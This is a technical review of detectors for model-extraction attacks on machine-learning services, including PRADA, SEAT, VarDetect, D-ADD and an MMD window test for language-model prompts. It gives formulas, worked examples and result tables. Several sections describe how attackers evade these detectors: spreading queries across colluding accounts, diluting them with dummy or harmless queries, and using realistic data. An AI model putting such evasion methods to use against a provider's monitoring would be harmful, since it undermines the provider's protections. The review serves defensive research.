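An attacker can avoid a limit on one account by using several. Yao and colleagues noticed that queries from the same attack produce similar distances, and used this to look for accounts under common control. FDINet first sets aside the accounts that look honest, then takes each remaining pair and compares the average distances of their queries with a t-test. The test statistic is:

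t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / (s · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the two averages, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of distance vectors, and s measures how much the values vary. The test converts t into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true averages were equal. If the p-value is above 0.05, FDINet treats the accounts as colluding.

The experiment simulated a service with 100 customers, of whom between 2 and 20 worked together. FDINet classified more than 91% of pairs of customers correctly for every attack. It struggled to distinguish two attacks that used the same image collection, but a provider may not mind that mistake, since both customers are hostile.

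The test might not expose a real group of colluding accounts. When a t-test finds no difference between two accounts, that is only weak evidence that they are the same, and with few queries per account, almost any two would appear to be colluding. The experiment avoided this problem by giving every account 50,000 queries, as many as a complete attack used in the earlier tests, but real colluders would use several accounts in order to send fewer queries from each.

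The 91% is also hard to interpret. As published, the formula averages over pairs of colluding accounts, so it doesn't count honest customers wrongly linked to an attack. If the average instead covers all pairs among the 100 customers, at most 190 of the 4,950 pairs collude, so a test that never detected collusion would score at least 96%.

### When the attacker has suitable data

All three designs rely on a difference between the attacker's data and the provider's. A detector that judges single queries in effect marks out a region R of possible inputs and flags whatever falls inside it. If honest queries follow a distribution P and attack queries a distribution Q, then:

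true positive rate − false positive rate = Q(R) − P(R)

When Q and P are the same, this is zero for every region, so no choice of features or threshold helps. The difference for the Caltech detector was fairly close to zero, at 19 percentage points. In the main tests, FDINet also had its lowest detection rates for natural images on CIFAR-10, where Yao and colleagues note that the attacker's collection overlaps with the target's. Atli and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker who knows the model's task can collect suitable natural data.

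An attacker who already has suitable data may have less to gain from extraction. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) trained copies of a CIFAR-10 model by querying it with part of its own training data. The copy reached 79.2% accuracy with 10% of the data and 92.1% with half of it, compared with the target's 95.5%. Copies trained on the images' true labels instead of the target's answers were about as accurate, so the target had mainly provided labels. The paper estimates that labelling all of CIFAR-10 commercially would cost $2,000 to $2,400.

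Out-of-distribution queries helped mainly attackers who had little real data. An attacker with half the training set gained at most 1.4% from adding them. Shafran and colleagues then made the target model return false but plausible answers to queries on which it had low confidence, which removed most of the benefit of the extra queries. This defence was less effective against some text queries because they resembled the real data.

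Content-based detection can't stop every attacker, but it may therefore still be worth having, because it can force attackers to obtain real data. It helps less when labels are more expensive than the data. A hospital's rival might have plenty of unlabelled scans and want only the diagnoses, and its queries would look exactly like a customer's.

### Honest customers with unusual data

A detector can also wrongly flag an honest customer whose data differ from the training data. Researchers distinguish semantic shift, where an input shows a new kind of thing, from covariate shift, where it shows a familiar kind of thing in an unfamiliar way. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detectors of unusual inputs, gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a classifier should still recognise. A provider should tolerate covariate shift, but detectors often don't. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023)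 found that every detector it tested reacted to it. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), methods that had been nearly perfect on a classic benchmark did much worse once the normal images included covariate-shifted ones.

*D-ADD* tested this with extraction queries. The target classified MNIST digits, and the attacker sent pictures of clothes. When honest customers sent MNIST digits, a detector based on the target's confidence caught 95% of attack queries while flagging 5% of honest ones. Detection fell to 43% at the same false positive rate when the customers sent handwritten digits from a different collection. For a CIFAR-10 target, a similar change in the honest pictures reduced detection from 66% to 42%.

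None of the three main designs was tested with honest customers whose images came from outside the target's own data set. In SAME's best result for natural images, the target was trained on MNIST and the attacker sent handwritten digits from a related collection, EMNIST. SAME caught 95% of the attacker's digits while flagging only 1.3% of the MNIST digits. A detector that sensitive to the source of the digits would probably also flag an honest customer whose digits came from a different scanner.

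Pooling a customer's queries works when an honest customer sends an occasional odd image. But a clinic with an unusual scanner sends odd images every time, so 50 of them together look more suspicious than one.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scoring rules won't fix such errors. A classifier learns only the features that tell its own classes apart, which may not reveal whether an input is new. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance between features to detect dogs. The detector ranked a dog as more unusual than a normal image only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. FDINet also measures distances at earlier layers, which may help, but it still relies on features the target model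 learned for another purpose.

### What counts as unusual for a language model

For a language model trained to do one task, a provider can still roughly describe a normal query. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) defended two models based on BERT, an early language model. The first judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the second answered questions about a paragraph. They trained a detector to separate real queries from fake ones built from Wikipedia text, and it was about 99% accurate for both models. It did equally well on random strings of words, but its accuracy for the sentence-pair model fell to 87% on real queries with the words shuffled. To avoid flagging valid questions from unfamiliar fields, Krishna and colleagues recommend the method only where attackers can't easily collect real queries.

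A general-purpose language model has no such narrow task, and its training text is so vast that it is difficult to say what it leaves out, as *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) points out. The provider can therefore hardly judge whether a query is "out of distribution" if that means "unlike anything in the training data". To get a clean case, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, and then added some. The provider of a commercial model could not be as sure of what its model had never seen.

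A more workable test is whether a query is irrelevant to the job the model is deployed for. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) applies this test by using a small additional model to track how a language model's internal activity changes from layer to layer. A bank could use such a filter to keep its customer-service assistant from answering questions about chemistry. The filter would do little to stop an attacker from extracting the assistant's banking skills, because the attacker would ask about banking.

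The provider could also compare a prompt with its normal traffic, which for a general assistant includes homework, code, recipes and medical questions. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) note in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* that extraction prompts often look harmless individually, because attackers take them from ordinary text and realistic tasks. They adapted two standard methods of scoring how unusual an input is to this traffic, and both raised false alarms about 14% of the time, even though each decision drew on 1,500 queries.

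## Tracking one account's queries over time

Content-based detectors work poorly when an attacker's data resemble a customer's. A provider that stores each account's queries can also estimate how much its answers have revealed to that account, or look for patterns that single queries don't show. Chen and colleagues looked for such patterns to detect searches for adversarial examples.

### Estimating how much an account has learned

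The most direct approach is to train a copy of the model on each account's queries and answers, as an attacker would. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor that does this for decision trees, which classify a record through a series of questions such as "is the income above 30,000?". Each route through the questions ends at a leaf, which gives the label.

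The monitor judges its copy on a validation set S, which the model's owner supplies. It uses entropy H, a measure in bits of how mixed the labels in a group are. A good tree sorts a mixed set into leaves that each contain mostly one label. The information gain of a tree T is the resulting fall in entropy:

IG(S, T) = H(S) − Σ_l (|S_l| / |S|) · H(S_l)

S_l is the group of validation records that reach leaf l. If T_u is the copy trained on the queries of account u, and T_O is the owner's tree, then:

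extraction status of u = 100 · IG(S, T_u) / IG(S, T_O)

The monitor warns the owner when this percentage passes a chosen threshold.

Suppose the validation set has 50 records labelled "yes" and 50 labelled "no", so its entropy is 1 bit. The copy sorts them into two leaves of 50, each with 40 records of one label and 10 of the other, for a gain of 0.28 bits. The owner's tree splits them 45 to 5 in each leaf and gains 0.53 bits, so the extraction status is 52%. The copy is already right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the original. Many thieves would consider that a success, so an owner who waited for a status of 80% or 90% would get the warning late.

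The same calculation works for a group of accounts if the monitor pools their queries. Checking every possible group is impractical, since 100 accounts contain about 75 million groups of five. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore use a greedy search, which starts with the account that has the highest gain and repeatedly adds the one that raises the group's gain most. Finding a group of five among 100 accounts this way requires building 490 trees. The search may miss the group with the highest gain, and the group it finds may not be colluding, because the gain only measures what those customers could learn if they shared their answers.

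Storing every query and retraining trees takes a lot of memory and computation, so a second version keeps only a summary. For each leaf, it records the lowest and highest value of each feature in the account's queries. These limits form a box. For each class, the monitor adds up the volumes of the account's boxes and compares the total with the volume the class occupies in the real tree. Suppose a leaf covers incomes from 0 to 100 (in thousands) and ages from 20 to 60. An account whose queries there range from 20 to 70 in income and from 30 to 50 in age has covered 1,000 of 4,000 units, or 25%. A tree with seven leaves and two features needs only 28 numbers per account, however many queries arrive.

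Volume understates an account's coverage when there are many features. If an account had covered 90% of the range of each of 20 features, its box would have only 12% of the leaf's volume. This version also ignores categorical features.

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, object that Kesarwani and colleagues did not measure false alarms, which might be common because an honest customer can also explore much of the input space. This criticism is fair if the provider intends to close accounts, but the monitor is still useful for measuring exposure, because a customer who could rebuild the model is a risk whatever the queries were originally for. The bigger limitation is the type of model. Kesarwani and colleagues expected their techniques to extend beyond decision trees, but Juuti and colleagues argue that they don't suit neural networks, whose boundaries are far more complicated.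 Training a separate network for every account would also take much more computation than growing a tree.

### PRADA's test of the gaps between queries

PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues propose, does not estimate what an account has learned. It checks whether the distances between an account's queries look natural. For each new query x, it does the following:

1. The target model assigns x a class c.
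2. PRADA measures the distance from x to each stored query of class c from the same account and keeps the smallest, d_min. For images, this is the ordinary Euclidean distance between pixel values.
3. It adds d_min to the account's list of distances, D. It stores x itself only if d_min is above a limit that it updates for each class, so near-duplicates don't fill the memory.
4. Once D holds more than 100 distances, PRADA sets aside any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. It then computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W for the rest.
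5. It raises an alarm if W is below a threshold δ.

W measures how closely a set of numbers fits a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean, and the constants aᵢ come from the expected values of a sorted sample from a normal distribution. The closer W is to 1, the better the distances fit a normal distribution.

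The attacks that PRADA targets modify seed images by a fixed amount, which affects the distances between queries. In Papernot and colleagues' attack, each pixel changes by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so if none reaches either end of the scale, the modified image is always 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from its seed.

Here are two invented lists of ten distances, far fewer than PRADA would wait for:

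- **Honest customer:** 3.1, 3.9, 4.4, 4.7, 5.0, 5.2, 5.5, 5.9, 6.3, 7.0. W is 0.998.
- **Attacker:** 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 4.4, 5.2, 6.3. W is 0.66.

Neither list has a value extreme enough to remove. With the 0.96 threshold that Juuti and colleagues used for MNIST, only the second list triggers an alarm.

Juuti and colleagues justify PRADA's test by citing the result that the distance between two random points in a bounded space is almost normally distributed. But PRADA records the distance from each query to the nearest of many earlier ones, which tends to shrink as the history grows, so the result doesn't strictly apply. Operators therefore have to check for each model whether legitimate traffic passes the test.

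### How soon PRADA raises an alarm

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on models that classify MNIST digits and German traffic signs. They ran Tramèr and colleagues' attack on neural networks, Papernot and colleagues' attack, and two new attacks of their own, T-RND and COLOR. The false alarm rate is the share of 50-query batches from honest customers that triggered at least one alarm. The last four columns give the number of queries the attacker had sent when PRADA raised the alarm.

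| Target and threshold | False alarms | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | – |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1%* | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

\* Excludes honest customers who sent sequences of pictures of the same sign.

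PRADA usually raises the alarm soon after the attacker starts sending artificial images. The attacks that modify seeds began with 100 genuine digits or 430 genuine signs, and Tramèr and colleagues' attack began with 5,000 random images. PRADA did not flag these opening queries. An attacker with enough real images to need no artificial ones would never trigger the alarm, and neither would one who copies a logistic regression with 41 queries.

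Juuti and colleagues claim that PRADA detects all earlier extraction attacks without false positives, and this holds for the attacks by Tramèr and Papernot. T-RND, an attack Juuti and colleagues designed themselves, is harder to detect. On traffic signs it makes larger changes to the images, and the resulting distances happen to resemble those between natural images. Detecting it requires a threshold of 0.94, which would cause many false alarms for a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. They simulated this with 207 sequences of 30 pictures each and concluded that PRADA may not be reliable enough for every application.

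One proposal is for the provider to choose the threshold during a trial period with only honest traffic, so the range of honest customers in that period matters a great deal. At a threshold of 0.90, the false alarm rate of 0.6% means about one wrongly flagged batch for every 8,300 honest queries.

An attacker who knows how PRADA works can hide the pattern among dummy queries. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes between three and ten dummies for each useful query. Hiding 1,600 queries from Papernot and colleagues' attack on the digit model would take 14,274 dummies. The real number may be higher, because Juuti and colleagues only calculated the distances the attacker would need. They did not produce images with those distances, and several simple ways of doing so failed. They also acknowledge that an attacker with enough accounts can avoid the test.

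PRADA's memory use depends on the size of the inputs. For a customer who had sent 6,000 legitimate queries, it used between 1.0 and 1.9 megabytes on the digit model and between 28 and 30 megabytes on the traffic sign model. Juuti and colleagues consider this reasonable for a few hundred simultaneous customers, which would take a few gigabytes. A million such customers would take up to 30 terabytes, and more if they sent full-size photographs.

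### SEAT counts pairs of similar queries

PRADA compares raw pixels, so two pictures that look alike to a person can count as far apart if one has been rotated. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their detector by comparing encodings. They suggested adversarially training the encoder and extending the detector to model extraction as future work. *SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) did both, using an adversarially trained encoder to detect model extraction.

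Like the encoder in the earlier detector, SEAT's similarity encoder places a picture and slightly modified versions of it close together. It is adversarially trained to do so even when the modifications are meant to separate them. 张's lecture slides on extraction detectors, *深度神经网络模型窃取检测方法* (2023), describe how SEAT uses this encoder. SEAT encodes each new query and finds the nearest earlier encoding from the same account. If the distance is below a threshold, the two queries count as a similar pair. The provider cancels an account that accumulates too many pairs.

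Unlike PRADA, SEAT doesn't need an account's whole query history to follow a particular distribution. Adding unrelated dummy queries can make the distances between queries look more normally distributed, but it doesn't remove the pairs of similar queries that SEAT counts.

Zhang and colleagues counted the accounts an attacker needed to finish an attack, since each cancellation forces the attacker to open another. Attackers who modified seed images without adapting to SEAT lost at least 29 accounts. Adaptive attackers needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts with SEAT as without it, so an attack that would otherwise need one account would need roughly 4 to 16. That is a serious obstacle if the provider checks company records before opening an account, but a minor one if an email address is enough. PRADA led to more cancellations than SEAT when attackers did not adapt, but SEAT did better when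 they did.

张's slides give an error rate below 0.05% for honest users, but don't specify whether this refers to accounts or queries. The distinction matters because SEAT's count of similar pairs can only rise. If an honest customer sends a similar pair by chance once in every 1,000 queries and the limit is 50 pairs, the customer will lose the account after about 50,000 queries. 张 also points out that a customer may resend the same pictures by mistake, or photograph identical twins. A provider could reduce the problem by counting only recent pairs or ignoring exact duplicates, though an attacker could then spread an attack over a longer period.

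### Attacks with no unusual gaps

Both PRADA and SEAT look for relationships between queries that arise when an attacker modifies seed images. They have much less to detect when each query is a separate image.

ES Attack, an extraction attack published in 2020, needs no real images. It creates each query from random noise and adjusts it using the substitute model. Its developers ran PRADA on 300,000 of these images from an attack on an MNIST model, and PRADA detected none of them. They believe the distances between the images were too small to detect, but this is not quite convincing because W depends on the shape of their distribution, not their size. More likely, the distances fit a bell curve well because the images have independent random starting points, as the theory behind PRADA predicts for random points.

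In the same test, PRADA took about 33 hours to process the 300,000 images, or 0.4 seconds per image, and the time per image grows as the account's history gets longer. A whole attack on this model would involve around 120 million queries.

PRADA also struggles to detect attackers who query with natural images. *D-ADD* compares PRADA's distances for honest customers with those for an attacker who sends pictures of clothes to an MNIST model, or CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 model. The attacker's W was only slightly lower. Even histories that mixed the attacker's photographs with genuine ones gave PRADA little evidence of an attack, because it measures how an account's queries are spaced, and pictures drawn at random from an ordinary collection are spaced much like any others.

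PRADA and SEAT are therefore better at detecting attackers who want to create adversarial examples than those who want to replace the product.

### VarDetect compares an account with the training data

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, also compare queries with the training data, but they judge an account's recent queries as a group. Their detector, VarDetect, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Similar images should have codes that lie near each other in the space of codes, called the latent space.

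Pal and colleagues trained the network on the provider's images and on copies of them with random noise added. The network converts each image into a code of 32 numbers. Training pushes the codes for clean images towards all 0s and the codes for noisy images towards all 5s. The training data include no attack queries, but the codes for such queries should fall nearer to those for noisy images than to those for clean ones.

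VarDetect keeps the last 100 queries from each account and compares their codes with those of the training images. The measure is maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD(A, B) = ‖ (1/|A|) Σ φ(a) − (1/|B|) Σ φ(b) ‖

A and B are the two sets of codes, and φ turns each code into a much longer list of features. If the two sets come from the same distribution, their average features should be almost equal and the result should be near zero. VarDetect raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. (Zhao and colleagues' survey attributes this measure to PRADA, which actually uses the Shapiro–Wilk test.)

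The experiments tested VarDetect against attackers who sent random synthetic images, modified seeds or natural images to models for clothing, traffic signs and house numbers. They also included two kinds of honest customer, one of which sent classes missing from the training data, such as new types of traffic sign. With a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect flagged every kind of attacker on all three models and neither kind of honest customer. At 0.25, it also flagged the honest customers with new classes on two of the models. At 1.0, it missed natural-image attacks on two models. The range of workable thresholds is therefore fairly narrow.

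Pal and colleagues then gave attackers a budget of 100,000 queries and had VarDetect block them at the first alarm. The table shows the substitute model's accuracy without VarDetect, then with it.

| Target's task | Random synthetic images | Modified seeds | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 25.3% → 7.6% | 84.7% → 75.5% | 81.1% → 12.2% |
| Traffic signs | 69.1% → 5.2% | 90.4% → 54.1% | 94.0% → 6.7% |
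| House numbers | 50.7% → 14.6% | 71.1% → 41.4% | 92.6% → 15.7% |

VarDetect was very effective against attacks that use natural images, which PRADA can hardly detect. It was less effective against attacks that modify seed images, probably because they start with genuine images that don't trigger the detector. On the clothing model, the blocked attacker still had a copy with 75.5% accuracy. Adversarial examples made with that copy fooled the target 63% of the time, compared with 69% without VarDetect. A provider worried about both kinds of attack has reason to run VarDetect alongside a detector such as SEAT.

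These results assume that a blocked attacker gives up instead of opening another account. It is also unclear which threshold produced them, because the paper gives both 0.25 and 0.5 for the same figures. If it was 0.25, the protection in the table would come with false alarms for some honest customers with unfamiliar classes.

An attacker can also dilute the attack with harmless queries. At a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect caught attackers when 15% of their queries were malicious, except when they sent natural images to the traffic-sign model, where it needed 25%. On the clothing model, it missed attackers who kept the share at 5%, though they had to send 20 queries for each useful one.

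In another test, the attacker had full access to VarDetect's encoder and tried to alter images so that their codes looked normal. Every attempt failed, which is surprising because neural networks are usually easy to fool with this much access. The attempts may have failed because the attack formula, as printed, moves each code away from the normal region instead of towards it. This could be a misprint, but if the experiment used the same formula, the failure is little evidence of VarDetect's robustness.

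If a provider stores only the codes, the last 100 queries take about 13 kilobytes per account, assuming four bytes per number. Unlike in PRADA, storage and work per query do not grow as the account ages, because the history has a fixed length.

### D-ADD uses a shorter window and compares each class

D-ADD also compares an account's recent queries with the training data, but it uses features that the target model already computes. The provider doesn't have to train another network or collect examples of attacks. Before the service opens, the provider calculates the average and the spread of these features for the training images in each class. When a query arrives, D-ADD takes these steps:

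1. It adds the query's features to a window of the account's latest queries. The experiments used windows of 16 or 32.
2. It groups the queries in the window by predicted class.
3. For each class c, it calculates the average μᵃ and the covariance matrix Σᵃ of the account's features. The covariance matrix describes how the features vary and how they vary together. D-ADD compares both with the training values μʳ and Σʳ, using the squared Fréchet distance:

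 d_c = ‖μʳ − μᵃ‖² + tr[ Σʳ + Σᵃ − 2(ΣʳΣᵃ)^½ ]

4. It adds the distances for all classes in the window, weighting each by its share n_c/N of the queries:

 score = Σ_c (n_c / N) · d_c

5. If the score is above a threshold, the customer gets a random answer instead of the model's.

With a single feature, d_c is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose this feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 for training pictures of cats, and an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 3 for dogs. An honest customer's window has 12 apparent cats, with an average of 11 and a standard deviation of 2, and 4 apparent dogs, whose average and standard deviation match the training data exactly. The score is 12/16 × 1 + 4/16 × 0 = 0.75. An attacker's window has 8 apparent cats, with an average of 14 and a standard deviation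 of 5, and 8 apparent dogs, with an average of 17 and a standard deviation of 4. The distance is 16 + 9 = 25 for cats and 9 + 1 = 10 for dogs, so the score is 8/16 × 25 + 8/16 × 10 = 17.5.

Comparing class by class protects honest customers who need only part of the model from being flagged. A customer who sends only pictures of cats would look unusual compared with the training data as a whole, but not compared with the training pictures of cats. But if a customer uses all ten classes, a window of 16 queries contains fewer than two per class on average, so the estimate of the spread must be very rough, and detection probably depends mostly on the averages.

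D-ADD also adjusts for customers whose images differ from the training data in background or resolution. Before calculating the score, it shifts each query's features towards the centre of the class the model predicts. On the CIFAR-100 model, with a window of 32, this reduced the share of attacks it missed from over 30% to under 5%.

The table shows the share of natural-image attacks that PRADA and D-ADD each caught with their thresholds set to flag 5% of honest cases. In the last two rows, the honest customers' images also came from a different collection than the training data.

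| Target's training data | Honest queries | Attack queries | PRADA | D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | Clothes | 4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 30% | 95% |
| Flowers | Flowers | Indoor scenes | 82% | 100% |
| MNIST | Other handwritten digits | Clothes | 0% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar photographs | CIFAR-100 | 51% | 94% |

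A detector that flagged cases at random would catch 5%, so in three of these six tests PRADA was no better than chance. D-ADD performed much better when honest customers had unfamiliar images, the condition in which the confidence-based detector in the same experiments had failed. But the evidence covers only two models, and the attackers' images were still less like the training data than the customers' were. D-ADD depends on this difference, as content-based detectors do.

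The random answers made the stolen models almost useless. In a Knockoff Nets attack on CIFAR-10, the copy's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 12.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The target's accuracy on ordinary test images did not change on CIFAR-10 and never fell by as much as half a percentage point on the other datasets tested.

D-ADD also resisted attackers who mixed a few real images into their queries. With 5,000 real CIFAR-10 images spread among the other queries, the copy reached only 27.5%. A copy trained on correct answers to those 5,000 images alone reached 70.5%, so an attacker would have done better to send only the real images. The real images numbered less than a tenth of the other queries, so the test doesn't show what happens when they make up a larger share.

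Tracking an account's queries takes little time or memory. D-ADD added less than 5 milliseconds per query. A window of 64 queries with 256 features each takes 64 kilobytes, so one gigabyte is enough for 16,384 accounts. Adapted versions of PRADA and SEAT also work on text, whereas D-ADD's class-by-class comparison is built for image classifiers.

The short window also helps against an attacker with many accounts, because each account can send only a few queries before its score reflects them. D-ADD fills a new account's window with training images so that honest newcomers don't get random answers, but this also gives attackers a brief grace period. *D-ADD* estimates that evading the detector would take thousands of accounts, based on Knockoff Nets needing 6 million queries. The paper's own Knockoff Nets attack on CIFAR-10 used only 50,000, but that would still take more than 3,000 accounts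 if each received 16 correct answers before detection.

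## Testing windows of language-model traffic

D-ADD's comparison by class does not work for a general language model, because such a model does not sort its inputs into classes. A single prompt also rarely shows why someone sent it. A request to solve a school maths problem could come from a pupil, a teacher, a company trying out the model or someone collecting answers to train a rival.

An extraction attacker has to send many prompts that together serve one purpose. A thousand maths problems, for example, look different from the mixture in ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues therefore test a window of traffic, a batch of prompts that the provider judges as a whole. The window can hold prompts from one account, several accounts, or everyone who used the service in a short period.

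### How the comparison works

The detector needs a store of past prompts that the provider believes to be honest. It then takes these steps:

1. A sentence encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The detector draws a batch of stored prompts at random, as large as the window, and measures how far the two batches differ.
3. It repeats this with 20 random batches and averages the results.
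4. It flags the window if the average is above a threshold.

The measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which VarDetect also applies to the codes of images. For a benign batch X of m prompts and a window Y of n prompts, the squared version is:

MMD²(X, Y) = (1 / m(m−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1 / n(n−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2 / mn) Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The kernel k gives the similarity of two prompts, from near 0 for unrelated prompts to 1 for identical ones. The first term is the average similarity within the benign batch, the second is the average within the window, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between benign prompts and window prompts. Suppose these averages are 0.30 within the benign batch, 0.50 within the window, and 0.25 between them. Then MMD² is 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30. If the window were ordinary traffic, all three averages would be about 0.30 and MMD²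 would be close to zero.

The provider needs no examples of attacks to set the threshold. It compares 1,000 pairs of benign batches and uses the 95th percentile of the results, the value that only 5% of them exceed.

Attackers can dilute their prompts with harmless ones. If a share ρ of the window comes from an attack, the expected MMD² is ρ² times the value for a pure attack window. In the example, a 10% share reduces 0.30 to 0.003, and a 5% share reduces it to 0.00075. Chance variation in MMD² is inversely proportional to the window's size, so an attacker who halves the share forces the provider to use a window about four times as long.

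The windows are large because smaller ones often miss attacks that make up a small share of the traffic. In tests on five of the attacks, when 10% of the prompts came from an attack, it was detected only 4.8% of the time with a window of 100 prompts, but 93.6% of the time with a window of 1,500. An account that sends 50 prompts a day would take a month to fill the larger window.

### Results against six other detectors

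Liu and colleagues ran 14 tests, each pairing the prompts of a published extraction attack with honest prompts. The attack prompts were medical questions, reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template, or random or Wikipedia-based text used to copy single-task models. The honest prompts mostly came from standard data sets for the target's task, such as film reviews or news articles. For the medical attack, they came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

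The tests included six other detectors, adapted to the same encoder or the same text. PRADA examined the distances between prompts, SEAT counted similar pairs, and CAP measured how widely an account's prompts ranged. DATE is a network that learns what normal text looks like by detecting replaced words. Mahalanobis distance and an energy score are standard measures of how unusual an input is. Every detector set its thresholds from benign prompts alone. The table gives the share of 1,500-prompt windows each flagged.

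| Detector | Honest windows | 5% attack prompts | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Energy score | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
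| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 86.0% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

MMD flagged six of 2,100 honest windows, a false positive rate of 0.3%. Mahalanobis distance detected more of the most diluted attacks, but its thresholds were unreliable. In the medical test, it flagged every honest window with one random seed and none with the other two.

Detection rates varied widely between attacks. With a 5% attack share, MMD caught every window that contained the templated questions, but only 4% of windows in two tests where the attacker sent Wikipedia text to a model that answers questions about Wikipedia passages. With a 10% share, it caught 61% and 51% of windows in those tests. The detector responds to differences in subject and style, so it does badly when the attacker's text resembles the customers'.

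The comparison is also somewhat unfair to PRADA, SEAT and CAP. Their adapted versions flag a window that deviates from benign traffic in either direction, because text attacks deviated in both. In a separate run, this change raised SEAT's detection of pure attacks from 64.3% to 100% and its false-alarm rate from 7.0% to 13.0%. Without such changes, the older detectors were useless on text. PRADA's original procedure flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, and SEAT's flagged 14.3% and 15.0%.

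### Why a 95th-percentile threshold gave 0.3% false alarms

A threshold at the 95th percentile of benign comparisons should flag about 5% of benign windows. MMD flagged far fewer because the provider sets the threshold from single comparisons but judges each window by the average of 20 comparisons, which varies less.

A comparison of two benign batches is never exactly zero. Part of the variation comes from chance peculiarities of the reference batch, part from those of the window, and part from how the two happen to match. For batches of equal size, the formula gives these parts variances in the ratio 2 : 2 : 4. Averaging over L independent reference batches divides the first and third parts by L but leaves the window's own part alone:

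variance of the score ∝ 2 + 6/L

The score's relative variance is 8 with one reference batch and 2.3 when averaged over 20, so the standard deviation falls to √(2.3/8), or 54% of its former size. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95th percentile for single comparisons lies 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. The same threshold is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean for the averaged score, and an honest window would exceed it about 0.1% of the time. With five batches, the predicted rate is about 0.5%.

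The measurements fit this fairly well. Liu and colleagues found a false positive rate of 5.3% with one reference batch, 0.3% with five, 1.1% with ten and 0.3% with 20. Averaging therefore acts as a stricter threshold, and the false positive rate is no longer the 5% that a 95th-percentile threshold implies. Averaging also improves the detector, because it removes noise without removing the signal. Detection at a 5% attack share rose slightly, from 56.4% with one batch to 60.9% with 20.

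### How many alarms would be correct

Even 0.3% is a lot of false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider tests a million windows and one in 1,000 is a pure attack. The detector catches all 1,000 attack windows and also flags 0.3% of the 999,000 honest ones, which is 2,997. Only 1,000 of the 3,997 alarms are correct, or about a quarter. In general, if a share π of windows contain an attack:

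share of alarms that are correct = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

| Attack windows | Attack prompts in each | Detector | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | MMD | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | MMD | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | MMD | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | PRADA | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | SEAT | 0.7% |

These figures are sensitive to the false positive rate, which was estimated from six false alarms. If the true rate were 1%, only 9% of alarms would be correct in the first case. A provider could wait for a second alarm from the same account. Two alarms in a row would be right about 99% of the time if the errors were independent, but a customer whose unusual work triggers one false alarm will trigger more for the same reason. An alarm is therefore a better reason to investigate an account than to close it.

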